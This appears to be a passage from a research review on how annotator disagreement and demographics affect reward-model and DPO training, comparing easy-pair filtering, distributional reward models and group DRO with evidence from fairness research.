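Ideally, a reward model would give similar rewards to two responses when people disagree about them. Zhang and colleagues found that standard models often don't. On HelpSteer2, a model trained on aggregated scores predicted these average gaps between the two responses:

| Type of pair | Predicted gap |
| --- | --- |
| Annotators agree on a winner | 1.57 |
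| Strong preferences on both sides | 1.34 |
| All diverging pairs | 1.22 |
| Annotators agree on a tie | 0.86 |

The pairs with strong preferences on both sides look more like agreed wins than like ties.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a small gap could identify strongly contested pairs. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a random contested pair has a smaller gap than a random pair from the comparison set, so guessing scores 0.5. The standard reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, and training on every annotator's label instead of the majority's made little difference. Scores below 0.5 are odd given the averages above, but the comparison set may have included ties, which have the smallest gaps. A filter that drops pairs with small predicted gaps would therefore be a poor way to find contested pairs.

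Unlike the gap, loss depends on which response the annotator chose. A loss filter can remove the dissenting labels and keep the rest, as with the 80/20 pair, which makes a contested pair look unanimous. If a majority vote has already merged the labels, the pair may count as easy from the start.

In classification, models tend to be less confident on examples that annotators disagree about. *Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model* (2024) trained models on majority-vote labels from three datasets of subjective judgments. The models were less confident in a label when more annotators had disagreed with it, even though the models had no information about the disagreement. No study seems to have measured whether DPO loss on human preference pairs is similarly related to annotator disagreement.

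### Telling a near-tie from an even split

Zhang and colleagues propose distributional reward models, which predict a range of rewards instead of a single number. One version predicts a mean reward $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each response. $\sigma$ should be large when some people love a response and others dislike it. The model learns from how strongly each annotator preferred a response. A reward difference below 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong one. A pair looks contested when the standard deviations are large relative to the difference in means.

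On MultiPref, this model had an AUROC of 0.615 at identifying contested pairs, compared with 0.458 for a Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels. It predicted annotators' choices about as accurately as the Bradley-Terry model. On HelpSteer2, a version that predicts the distribution of annotators' scores reached 0.648, compared with 0.489 for the best standard model. Even at 0.648, the model ranks the less contested of two pairs as more contested about 35% of the time, so a developer who used it to filter or protect pairs would make many mistakes.

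Strength ratings matter because choices alone can't distinguish a near-tie from an even split. If rewards follow normal distributions, the probability that response A beats response B is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. When the means are equal, the probability is 50% for any $\sigma$. It makes no difference whether everyone is nearly indifferent or half the people strongly prefer each response.

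Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove a related result, that multiplying every response's mean and standard deviation by the same positive number leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. Comparisons alone therefore can't determine the size of either. They solve this by also labelling whether each response clears a low and a high quality threshold. For example, if a response has an 84% chance of exceeding a low threshold of −1 and a 50% chance of exceeding a high threshold of 1, its mean must be 1 and its standard deviation about 2.

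Fang and colleagues report better results than other methods on four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2, but they derive the threshold labels from the scores of other reward models or AI judges. The learned standard deviation may therefore partly reflect how hard those scores are to predict rather than how much people differ.

Researchers can also ask annotators for their reasons, but an experiment by Wu suggests that these are weak evidence. Fifty people chose between pairs of AI responses and then explained their choices. In 200 trials, the explanation page secretly presented the rejected response as their choice, and they noticed only 9% of the time. One participant praised the swapped response as specific and accurate, although it called Lucifer a planet. A convincing explanation therefore doesn't prove that the recorded label matches what the annotator chose. Xu and colleagues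 cite another study in which annotators' reasons helped explain disagreements but didn't fully separate errors from real variation.

A more direct test would be to have the same annotators repeat the comparison later. If they reverse their choice, the first label was probably an error or a near-tie. If they repeat it and others consistently choose the opposite, the disagreement is probably real. But this at least doubles the cost of labelling, and a consistent annotator may still have misunderstood the instructions.

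### What dropping hard pairs costs

Dropping examples that annotators disagree on may do little harm when the goal is a single correct answer. In *A Petri Dish for Histopathology Image Analysis* (2021), seven annotators classified images of tissue. Leaving out images on which only four or five of them agreed made little difference to a model's performance, and leaving out only the four-to-three splits improved it slightly. Many of the disagreements in MultiPref, however, have no single correct answer.

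Even pairs that look like near-ties can contain useful information. Wu flipped 30% of the labels in Anthropic's comparison data and trained two small reward models on the result. Flipping the pairs with the largest margins left the models' ability to tell good responses from bad largely intact, but flipping those with the smallest margins nearly destroyed it. If the small-margin labels had been coin tosses, flipping them would have done no harm. (Wrong labels can do more damage than missing ones, so this doesn't show that dropping the pairs would be equally costly.)

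Most results for easy-pair methods also come from benchmarks that are poorly suited to detecting a loss of minority or contested preferences. Zhang and colleagues applied Arena-Hard's judging prompt to the pairs in MultiPref. The AI judge picked a winner in 73.8% of pairs where annotators' preferences diverged, about as often as in pairs where annotators agreed on a winner (73.1%). When annotators disagreed about whether the model should comply with a request or refuse, the judge chose the compliant response 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time.

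They found the same tendency in WildBench, another benchmark with an AI judge. Of the 50 prompts that their model rated most divisive, 21 involved a choice between complying and refusing, and the judge always preferred compliance. In another six, one of the models asked the user to clarify an unclear request, and that model lost five of the six comparisons. A model that learned from dissenting annotators to refuse or ask for clarification in such cases could therefore score lower on the benchmark, and filtering out those annotators' labels could look like an improvement.

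## What preference data with annotator demographics show

Dropping hard pairs would hurt demographic minorities most if their members gave the dissenting labels more often than other annotators. Group DRO could then help them, if the people in each recorded group want similar things. Several datasets record annotators' demographics, so both conditions can be checked. Nobody seems to have published the most direct check, a count of the labels from each group that an easy-pair filter removes, but researchers have measured how much groups differ from one another and how much people differ within them.

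### Who the annotators were

| | PRISM | DICES-350 | DICES-990 | Community Alignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Annotators | 1,500 | 123 | 173 | 3,603 |
| Countries | 75 (by birth) | US | US, India | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India |
| Material | 8,011 conversations with 21 models | Safety of 350 conversations | Safety of 990 conversations | 233,319 comparisons |
| Annotators per item | 1 | 123 | 60–70 | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts |

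*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* draws on English speakers recruited through Prolific, a website for paid study participants. The researchers matched their British and American samples to the census on age, gender and ethnicity, and ran separate studies in 33 other countries. The sample still leans White, Western and educated. Participants also reported their religion, education, employment and marital status.

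Each PRISM participant wrote a prompt, received answers from up to four models, and scored each one on a slider recorded as 1 to 100. The conversation then continued with the highest-scoring model, which gave two answers per turn. These later answers were more alike and scored closer together, so a filter for large quality gaps would mostly keep comparisons from the first turn. It would also drop more comparisons from someone who uses only the middle of the slider than from someone who uses its ends, even if both rank the answers identically. If some groups use a narrower range of the slider than others, the filter would drop more of their comparisons for that reason alone.

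*DICES Dataset* contains judgments of single responses, so both families of methods would need the ratings turned into pairs before training. People had deliberately provoked a chatbot, and raters judged whether its last reply was safe. The dataset's strength is that every rater in DICES-350 judged every conversation. The researchers aimed for equal numbers of raters in 12 groups, which combined three age bands with four racial or ethnic categories.

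Community Alignment is the only one of these datasets with comparisons, demographic information and many annotators on the same prompt. Zhang and colleagues hired the annotators through a data-labelling platform. Annotators chose the best of four responses to shared prompts and to their own prompts. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM. A subset of 2,215 annotators is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity within each country.

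### How far groups differ

The clearest effect sizes come from *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), presented at the AAAI conference in 2026. The study had 1,095 participants in the United States and Germany, who each rated five responses to gender-related prompts on toxicity and four other qualities. About three people rated each of the 1,761 responses.

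Its best-known result, that men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did, refers to a difference in odds rather than in ratings. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 0.82 times women's. If a woman has a 50% chance of agreeing that a response is toxic, an otherwise similar man has a 45% chance. The table converts all the statistically significant results in the same way.

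| Quality | Groups compared | Odds ratio | Chance of agreeing, if 50% in the second group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toxicity | Men, women | 0.82 | 45% |
| Stereotypical bias | Men, women | 0.79 | 44% |
| Emotional awareness | Conservatives, liberals | 1.27 | 56% |
| Emotional awareness | Black, White | 1.44 | 59% |
| Sensitivity | Conservatives, liberals | 1.28 | 56% |
| Sensitivity | Black, White | 1.58 | 61% |
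| Helpfulness | Aged 51–60, aged 18–30 | 0.59 | 37% |

Ali and colleagues estimated 70 demographic effects, of which seven were significant. These seven are probably not all flukes, because chance alone would produce only about one result this strong in 70. But the effects are small compared with the differences between individuals. With equal numbers of men and women, if 45% of one group and 50% of the other call a response toxic, gender explains about 0.2% of the variation in those judgments.

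Differences in average ratings are also weak evidence of differences in preference between two responses. If men only had a higher threshold than women for calling anything toxic, both groups would still rank any two responses in the same order. The difference would cancel out of a preference pair, as a constant added to both rewards does. Two groups could also give the same average rating and still rank the responses in opposite orders.

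A training experiment in the same study comes closer to measuring preferences. Ali and colleagues trained seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters with DPO, using equal amounts of data from contrasting groups. On a scale from 0 to 1, the outputs were 0.035 less toxic after training on women's ratings than on men's. Emotional awareness was 0.049 higher with liberals' ratings than with conservatives', and 0.046 higher with White participants' ratings than with Black participants'. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, about seven times the difference between using women's and men's ratings.

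GPT-4o-mini scored these outputs, so the experiment shows that the source of the labels changes a model, but it doesn't show which users benefit. Black participants saw emotional awareness in more responses than White participants did. A model trained on Black participants' ratings could get a lower score from GPT-4o-mini and still suit Black users better.

Single items can divide groups far more than these averages suggest. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, describe a DICES conversation in which a user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. The 34-percentage-point gap has a margin of error of about 27 points. The researchers chose the conversation as an illustration,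 so it isn't typical.

PRISM has a similar problem with small samples. It ranked 21 models by participants' scores, and Mistral-7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall, while Llama-7B ranked seven places lower among those in Asia. But the order of the top ten models also varied a lot across random samples of 100 participants, so some of the regional shifts may be chance.

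### How far people differ within a group

Even in the lynching example, race explains only about 11% of the variation in the Black and White raters' answers. Nearly a third of the Black raters did not call the reply unsafe, and more than a third of the White raters did. A model trained only on the Black raters' answers could not get its average loss on this conversation below 0.61, while a 50-50 guess would get 0.69. Most of the model's loss comes from disagreement among the Black raters, which weighting the groups differently cannot remove.

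Members of the same demographic group agreed on toxicity ratings more than chance would predict, but they were far from unanimous. Ali and colleagues measured agreement within each group with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Alpha was 0.38 among both women and men. Across the political and ethnic groups, it ranged from 0.33 for conservatives to 0.44 for Black participants.

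To tell whether a group is a meaningful unit, its internal agreement has to be compared with its agreement with everyone else. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, propose a simple ratio for this:

$$\text{group association index} = \frac{\text{agreement within the group}}{\text{agreement between the group and everyone else}}$$

A value above 1 means members agree with one another more than with outsiders. A value near 1 means the category is a poor predictor of the judgments, and a value below 1 suggests that some other division matters more.

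The lynching example illustrates the calculation, if the comparison covers only Black and White raters and counts "unsure" as not unsafe. Two randomly chosen Black raters give the same answer 56% of the time, two White raters 52%, and one of each 45%. The index is therefore 1.25 for Black raters and 1.17 for White raters on this conversation. Prabhakaran and colleagues calculate the index over a whole dataset, with measures such as Krippendorff's alpha in place of raw agreement. To test whether a result could be due to chance, they shuffle the demographic profiles among the raters many times and check how often the shuffled data give a more extreme result. Shuffling whole profiles keeps each person's ratings together, which matters because those ratings are not independent.

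Developers could calculate this index before choosing groups for group DRO. If a group has low internal agreement and an index near 1, its members have no shared preference that extra weight could protect.

Demographics also do little to predict individual ratings in the DICES data. Homan and colleagues analysed 252 raters with a statistical model that allows for differences between individual raters and between conversations. Neither race nor gender had a clear effect alone. When they let the effect of race vary with gender, age and education, the model's expected score on new ratings improved by only about 0.05%. All its demographic and other fixed factors together explained about 30% of the variation, but these included the phase of data collection, which was linked to the largest differences. (Age had a strong effect too, but the paper is inconsistent about its direction. The text reports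 fewer "safe" ratings from older raters, and a figure caption reports fewer "unsafe" ones.)

Nationality is also a broad category. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the five Community Alignment countries. They showed people hand-picked responses that differed on two dimensions of values: traditional and religious versus secular, and economic and physical security versus self-expression. In every country, a substantial share of people fell into each of the four combinations. Treating each country as one group, as Ramesh and colleagues did in their test of group weights, would therefore combine people who want opposite things.

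In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) found similar variety in the instructions PRISM participants wrote for an ideal AI. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, but some people meant claims with sources, some meant expert opinion, and others wanted unpopular views. Most other values were each mentioned by fewer than a quarter of participants. Participants also disagreed about whether an AI should have guardrails or a humanlike manner. The percentages understate support, because the answers averaged 40 words and people may want things they didn't think to mention. Many participants distinguished what an AI should do by default from what it should do on request, which a choice between two responses cannot record.

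### Whose labels a filter would remove

These effect sizes roughly indicate who loses when training emphasizes easy pairs. Suppose 90% of labels come from a larger group and 10% from a smaller one, and a filter removes every label that goes against the overall majority. In the first row below, the groups differ by 10 percentage points, close to the gap between Black and White participants on emotional awareness. The second row uses the percentages from the lynching example.

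| Gap between groups | Larger group's labels removed | Smaller group's labels removed | Smaller group's share of all removed labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 points | 40% | 50% | 12% |
| 34 points | 36% | 70% | 18% |

The filter removes a larger fraction of the smaller group's labels in both cases, and in the second that fraction is nearly twice the larger group's. Emphasizing easy pairs can therefore harm demographic minorities. But with differences this size, more than four-fifths of the removed labels come from dissenters in the larger group, and group DRO with these demographic groups would not specifically protect those dissenters.

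Removing whole annotators can also affect groups unequally. The DICES researchers excluded 19 of the 123 raters from DICES-350 for careless work, such as answering too fast or giving every conversation the same label. Going by the published counts before and after, they removed 14 of 61 men (23%) and 5 of 62 women (8%), including six of the 29 Black raters and none of the 22 Latine raters. With numbers this small, the differences could be partly chance, and the removed raters may really have been careless. However, Homan and colleagues say that one of the signs used to flag raters for a manual check was an unusually high rate of disagreement with other raters. That criterion makes sincere dissenters more likely to be flagged than people who agree with the majority.

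Agreement among raters doesn't prove that their label is correct. In 30% of the DICES-350 conversations, a safety expert chose "unsafe" although most of the crowd chose "safe", and the reverse happened in 4%. Keeping only the crowd's majority label in these conversations would have discarded the ratings that matched the expert's.

PRISM tested more directly what happens when one group decides for everyone. It repeatedly drew small sets of participants, let each set choose one of 21 models by average score, and measured how well the choice suited other people. In the American sample, choices by 100 White participants suited the population as a whole better than choices by 100 representative participants, but they suited non-White people worse, a loss that an average score would have hidden. Even the most popular model was people's first choice only 45% of the time when it appeared with three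 others. The experiment selected among finished models, so it doesn't measure the effect of weighting preference data during training.

### Keeping or discarding disagreement in training

Ali and colleagues also compared five ways of handling disagreement before DPO training. The table shows how much each reduced toxicity relative to the untrained models, on the same 0-to-1 scale.

| Training labels | Reduction in toxicity |
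| --- | --- |
| Every individual rating | 0.242 |
| Average rating, rounded | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 |
| One rater chosen for each response | 0.146 |
| Only responses on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. The researchers conclude that disagreement is a useful signal and that suppressing minority views weakens alignment.

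Averaging, however, worked nearly as well as keeping all the ratings, even though it merges them into one label per response, just as voting does. This is possibly because an average still reflects dissent. If two raters choose 1 on the five-point scale and a third chooses 5, the majority vote is 1 but the rounded average is 2. The experiment therefore supports keeping information about how strongly and how widely people object, but it doesn't show that each dissenting label has to stay in the training data.

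The last row comes closest to easy-pair emphasis in this study, with easiness defined by annotator agreement. But raters disagreed about roughly 85% of responses, so requiring unanimity would leave only about 260 of the 1,761. Ali and colleagues acknowledge this reduction but didn't train on a random sample of the same size, so the poor result could come from less data, the loss of contested responses, or both.

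Most users may want less toxic output, even if they disagree about individual responses, so a method can reduce toxicity and still fail people whose preferences conflict with the majority's. GPT-4o-mini scored toxicity here too. Its scores agreed with those of two human experts 85% of the time on 50 responses, but two experts can't represent the groups in the study.

### Preferences missing from the candidate responses

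Weights can only change the influence of comparisons that exist. Language models' default answers tend to express similar values, so annotators may never get the chance to choose what they want. Zhang and colleagues checked this with everyday prompts, such as requests for travel recommendations or help with writing. When models generated four responses independently, the set included at least one that expressed traditional values only 15% of the time, and one that emphasized security only 30% of the time. (They call the second kind "survival" values.)

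Raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, didn't reliably make the values more varied. Asking a single model to write four responses "that represent diverse values" worked much better, raising coverage to 60% for traditional values and 53% for security. Zhang and colleagues, who used this method to build Community Alignment, call it negatively correlated sampling because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely.

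They tested the effect on training with prompts from PRISM and three sets of candidate responses:

- independent samples from one Llama model
- PRISM's original responses from 21 models
- varied responses written together by the same Llama model

For each set, a GPT-4o judge chose the responses closest to a given value, and the researchers trained models on those choices with DPO and other methods. When judged on that value, models trained on either of the first two sets beat the originals only about half the time, while those trained on the varied responses won around 70% to 90% of the time. The labelling rule stayed the same throughout, so the experiment isolates the effect of the candidate responses. When the candidates hardly differed in their values, the models could learn little even from a judge that always favoured traditional values. The experiment doesn't test what people prefer,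 because the same AI judge supplied the labels and evaluated the results.

Reweighting can't fix this. If all four responses to a bereaved user are secular, a religious annotator's label only shows which one that person minds least. Religious annotators might make such choices almost at random, which would keep their group's loss high. Group DRO would then give the group more weight, and the model would learn more about the group's weak preferences between secular replies. If a few suitable pairs exist, extra weight can increase their influence on training, but it can't make the responses more varied.

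When candidate responses are more varied, people with different values can choose different ones, so annotators disagree on more pairs. A developer who filtered Community Alignment for high agreement would risk discarding the comparisons that the sampling method was designed to collect.

### Small and intersecting groups

Broad demographic categories can hide opposite rating patterns. Homan and colleagues estimate that East Asian women had 53.5% lower odds than White men of rating a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than White raters to choose an answer other than "safe". Grouping both as Asian women would partly cancel these differences, and group DRO would then rely on an average that describes neither group well.

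Dividing annotators into narrower groups leaves few people in each. After the exclusions, DICES-350 has 104 raters in five racial or ethnic categories, three age bands and two genders. Combining all three characteristics gives 30 groups with an average of 3.5 people each. The larger pool that Homan and colleagues analysed includes 10 Indigenous raters, and a group of 10 that splits evenly on a question has a margin of error of about 31 percentage points. Another 44 raters didn't report their race or ethnicity, so a developer would have to guess their group, leave them out or treat them as a separate group.

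Researchers often merge small groups, but the members of a merged group may have little in common. In the same analysis, the category "Other" consists of four Middle Eastern or North African raters, one person who chose "Other" and two who preferred not to answer. The estimated odds that these raters give an answer other than "safe" are 2.6 times those of White raters. Merging protects the raters' anonymity, but group DRO would treat these seven people as though they had a shared interest.

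Group DRO's correction for size makes this problem worse. In the study by Ali and colleagues, six of the 1,095 participants were American Indian or Alaska Native. If they formed their own group, each of their ratings would have about 183 times its normal effect whenever it was sampled in training. A single careless annotator could distort a sixth of the group's data, and the resulting high loss would cause the algorithm to give the group even more weight.

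Even when several annotators judge the same prompt, they may include no one from a small group. If a group makes up 10% of annotators and ten randomly chosen people judge a prompt, there is a 35% chance that none of them belongs to the group. Researchers can pool many prompts to estimate the group's general preferences, but they often can't tell whether its members disagree with others about a particular pair.

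### The missing comparison

No study seems to have trained models with both easy-pair emphasis and group DRO on data with known annotator demographics. The FinRegQA-EU study did compare Dr. DPO with group-robust DPO, but its labels came from AI judges who all agreed. Ali and colleagues trained on separate groups and varied how they handled disagreement, without using group DRO. (The GRPO in their results is the unrelated reinforcement learning method.)

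Community Alignment is the best available dataset for a direct test. Researchers could train the same model with uniform weighting, an easy-pair filter and group DRO, then measure how well each version predicts the choices of new annotators from each group. The shared prompts would let them report results on contested pairs separately. Without training a model, they could also use the published annotations to count how many labels an agreement filter would remove from each group.

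## What fairness research found about weighting by loss

Fairness researchers have tested similar ideas in classification for longer, and they can measure success more clearly. A test image has a label that everyone treats as correct, so they can count how often a model is right for each group. Many of the main experiments date from 2018 to 2023 and used models that are tiny by current standards. The accuracy figures are out of date, but the mechanisms behind them may still apply.

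These results are hard to apply to preferences mainly because classification examples have a correct label, which lets one model be right for every group at once. If two groups want opposite responses to the same prompts, every pair that a shared model ranks correctly for one group is wrong for the other, so its accuracy for the worse-off group can't exceed 50%. Large gains for the worst-off group can therefore carry over to preference training only where the groups' preferences are compatible or the prompt reveals who is asking.

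### How average loss can drive users away

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) models a service that keeps retraining on its own users' data. In each round, some users leave, and the share who leave is larger in groups with higher loss. New users join from every group at a constant rate, and the developer retrains the model on the current users' data. A badly served group therefore supplies less of the next training set, which makes the next model worse for that group.

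This can happen even if the groups start out equal. In one simulation, two groups of 1,000 users could share a classifier that was accurate for both, but the best classifier for one group alone was right only half the time for the other. Training on average loss was accurate for both groups at first. One group then became slightly smaller by chance, training began to favour the larger one, and in most runs the smaller group's accuracy fell rapidly after about 300 rounds. Robust training kept the smaller group's accuracy at about 80%, and reached 75% even when that group made up only 1% of the data.

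Another of their examples is closer to a contested preference. One group wants the answer −1, the other wants 1, and the model has to give everyone the same number. If the loss is the squared distance from the answer a user wants, two groups of equal size get 0, with a loss of 1 each. But this balance is unstable if the share of users who stay is $e^{-\text{loss}}$. The formulas imply that a small lead for either group grows by about 10% per round, until the model gives that group exactly what it wants. If the loss is the absolute distance, any majority immediately gets exactly the answer it wants. Similarly, when preferences split 80/20, DPO with a small $\beta$ makes the model write the majority's choice almost every time.

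Hashimoto and colleagues' remedy needs no group labels, only a lower limit on the size of the smallest group. For a threshold $\eta$, training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\ell-\eta,\,0)^2\big]$$

Examples with a loss $\ell$ below $\eta$ have no effect, and the weight of an example with a higher loss grows in proportion to $\ell - \eta$. When 90% of users want −1 and 10% want 1, minimising the average absolute distance gives about −1, while the robust method gives an answer close to 0. If the robust method were applied to the DPO loss on the earlier 80/20 pair, $\eta = 0.5$ would give $p = 0.55$, close to group DRO's 0.50.

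They call 0 the fair answer because it is equally far from what each group wants. That is a real compromise for numbers, but a reply halfway between a religious and a secular one might please nobody.

The robust loss is provably never lower than the loss of any group above the minimum size. The guarantee is most useful when everyone in a group has a similar loss. If a group does well on average but some of its members have very high losses, those members get the extra weight, and the worst-off group may get little of it. Preference data probably have this problem, since people with the same demographics often disagree.

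Hashimoto and colleagues also tested the method with people using an autocomplete keyboard. They trained simple language models on 366,361 tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, varying the proportion of each. Paid participants retyped ten tweets from one dialect, rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5, and said whether they would keep using the system. The researchers used the 1,000 responses to simulate how the user base would change. Robust training raised median satisfaction for African-American English from 3.7 to 4.0 and retention from 70% to 85%, but slightly lowered both figures for Standard American English.

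No real users left a service in this experiment, and the participants didn't necessarily speak the dialect they typed. Their comments suggested that they cared more about correct slang than about correct common words, so the training loss didn't fully reflect their satisfaction.

The feedback loop is a plausible risk for chatbots that learn from their users' ratings. It doesn't apply directly to a preference dataset that a company collects once from paid annotators. But something similar could happen if a data vendor keeps removing annotators who disagree with the rest, as the vendor for HelpSteer2 did, and doesn't replace them with people who hold similar views.

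### Group DRO needs regularization

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) applied group DRO to large neural networks on three tasks. In each task, a model could use a shortcut that worked for most examples but failed for a rare group.

- **Waterbirds**: the model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most waterbirds appear against water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.
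- **CelebA**: the model has to recognise blond hair in photos of celebrities. Blond men make up 1,387 of 162,770 images.
- **MultiNLI**: the model has to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" suggest a contradiction, but 1,521 of 206,175 pairs contain such a word although the second sentence does follow.

The table shows test accuracy for the worst group.

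| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average loss, usual settings | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO, usual settings | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
| Average loss, stopped early | 6.7% | 25.0% | 66.0% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |

With the usual settings, group DRO made almost no difference on two of the three tasks. The networks were large enough to fit nearly every training example under either method, so every group's training loss was close to zero and group DRO had little loss left to reduce. They had memorised the rare group's examples without learning a rule that worked on new ones.

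Group DRO did much better with strong regularization, which keeps a model from fitting its training data perfectly. One way to do this is to stop training early, and on the two image tasks a large penalty on the network's parameters worked about as well. With early stopping, group DRO's average accuracy was only 0.6 to 2.8 percentage points lower than with average-loss training.

(The early-stopping rows exaggerate the benefit, because stopping early made average-loss training much worse on the image tasks. When Sagawa and colleagues tuned each method separately, group DRO led by 28 points on Waterbirds, 41 on CelebA and 11 on MultiNLI.)

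Small groups are also easier to memorise. In one Waterbirds model, accuracy on the smallest group was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. Adding a term that is larger for smaller groups, $C/\sqrt{N_g}$, to each group's loss raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

In preference training, the need for regularization probably depends on how the labels were collected. Developers often make only one pass through the data, which works like early stopping. With more passes, a large model could memorise every label in a dataset such as PRISM, where each prompt has one annotator, even if the annotators have opposite preferences. If several people label the same pair and disagree, no model can fit all their labels, so the loss stays above zero and the group weights keep having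 an effect.

### Whether balancing the groups does as well

A simpler option than group DRO is to give every group the same total weight, or to discard data until all groups are as small as the smallest. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared these options in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, using the same three tasks and CivilComments, where the model must recognise toxic comments. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method on each dataset and ran each combination five times. The figures are again test accuracy for the worst group.

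| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average loss | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| Equal group weights | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Discarding data | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

Group DRO's lead came entirely from MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, discarding data averaged 82.2% and group DRO 81.3%, a difference well within the variation between runs. Discarding data also made training about seven times faster and barely depended on regularization, with its average falling by 1.5 points under weak regularization, compared with 10.3 for group DRO.

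Average-loss training also scored far higher on Waterbirds in Idrissi and colleagues' comparison (85.5%) than in Sagawa and colleagues' tuned comparison (63.7%). Idrissi and colleagues searched over more settings, so part of group DRO's earlier lead may have come from a poorly tuned baseline.

They suggest that MultiNLI is different because its shortcut helps with only a small share of the examples, so full balancing is too drastic. Sagawa and colleagues also saw equal weights fail on MultiNLI, where their model overemphasised the rare group at the expense of the rest. They point out that some groups are easier to fit than others. This agrees with Ramesh and colleagues' simulations of preference data, where group DRO had a clear advantage only when one group was harder to learn.

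For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove that some fixed set of weights leads to the group DRO solution. However, finding those weights requires solving the group DRO problem first, and for deep networks such weights may not exist.

Discarding data to make groups equal in size is less attractive for demographic groups, which can be very small. On Waterbirds, it leaves 224 of 4,795 images. If the smallest of five annotator groups supplied 1% of the pairs, it would leave 5% of the dataset.

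Idrissi and colleagues' most useful finding for preference training may be that group labels matter a lot when choosing between finished models. For every method, they used group labels to pick the settings with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data (examples held back from training). When they picked by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 15.6 points for average-loss training and 14.9 for group DRO. A developer who knows the demographics of only a few annotators might therefore do better to save those group labels for validation. This should work for preferences too, since it only requires checking how well each model predicts each group's choices.

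The validation data must contain enough people from each group, though. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared methods for correcting biased image classifiers when data is scarce. They found that having few minority examples made tuning unreliable. On most of their datasets, the smallest groups had only eight training images each, so a method that retrains a model's last layer on balanced data could use only 32 images. Group DRO could use all the images, but it typically needed several hundred passes through the data to reach its best validation accuracy.

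Exact balance may not be necessary either. In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed a simplified mathematical model with four groups. A perfectly balanced training set gave an average accuracy of 92.1% across the groups. A tenth of the mixtures they tried reached at least 91.8%, and some of these were far from balanced.

That is encouraging for anyone paying for annotators. But every group in Pan and colleagues' model follows the same rule, so examples from one group also help the others. If groups want opposite responses to the same prompts, a small change in the mixture can have a large effect.

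Whether robust training is worthwhile also depends on who ends up using the model. *Robust Satisficing Ensemble* (2026) compared a DRO method with average-loss training. The DRO method scored lower when the test population matched the training data (77.5 against 78.5), but higher at the largest population shift (69.9 against 67.1). A chatbot's users can differ a lot from the people who labelled its training data, so even a developer who cares only about the average user has a reason to want some robustness.

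Some of the correction can happen after training. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) studies classifiers that output a set of possible labels, and measures how often the set includes the correct one. Choosing a separate confidence threshold for each group made this rate much less dependent on the training method, though it doesn't make the classifier more accurate. The equivalent for a language model would be to adjust its answers for each group of users, which requires knowing which group a user belongs to.

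### Treating hard examples as noise

Noise-aware training assumes some labels are wrong and tries to limit their influence. It is the closest counterpart in classification to emphasizing easy pairs, where easy means low loss. DivideMix, a well-known method, sorts examples by loss and stops relying on the labels of those with high loss.

Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Impact of Label Errors on Model Disparity Metrics*, tested DivideMix and two other noise-aware methods on small photographs sorted into two classes. They inverted some images to create two groups, with 30% of the data in the minority, and flipped training labels at random. They measured calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

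Calibration for the majority stayed good as long as fewer than about 25% of the labels were wrong, but for the minority it got worse even at low error rates. Ordinary training had a similar weakness on census, credit and comment data, where errors in just 5% of the labels could noticeably change the results for smaller groups. The experiment therefore shows that noise-aware methods protect the majority better than the minority, but it doesn't show that the minority would be better off without them. Adebayo and colleagues suspect that a small group has too few correct labels to outweigh the wrong ones.

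The disadvantage would probably be larger in preference training. An inverted photograph shows the same object as the original, so the majority's examples still help the model classify the minority's. But if a minority sincerely prefers the opposite response, the majority's examples train the model against that preference, and all the minority's labels on that kind of prompt can look like errors.

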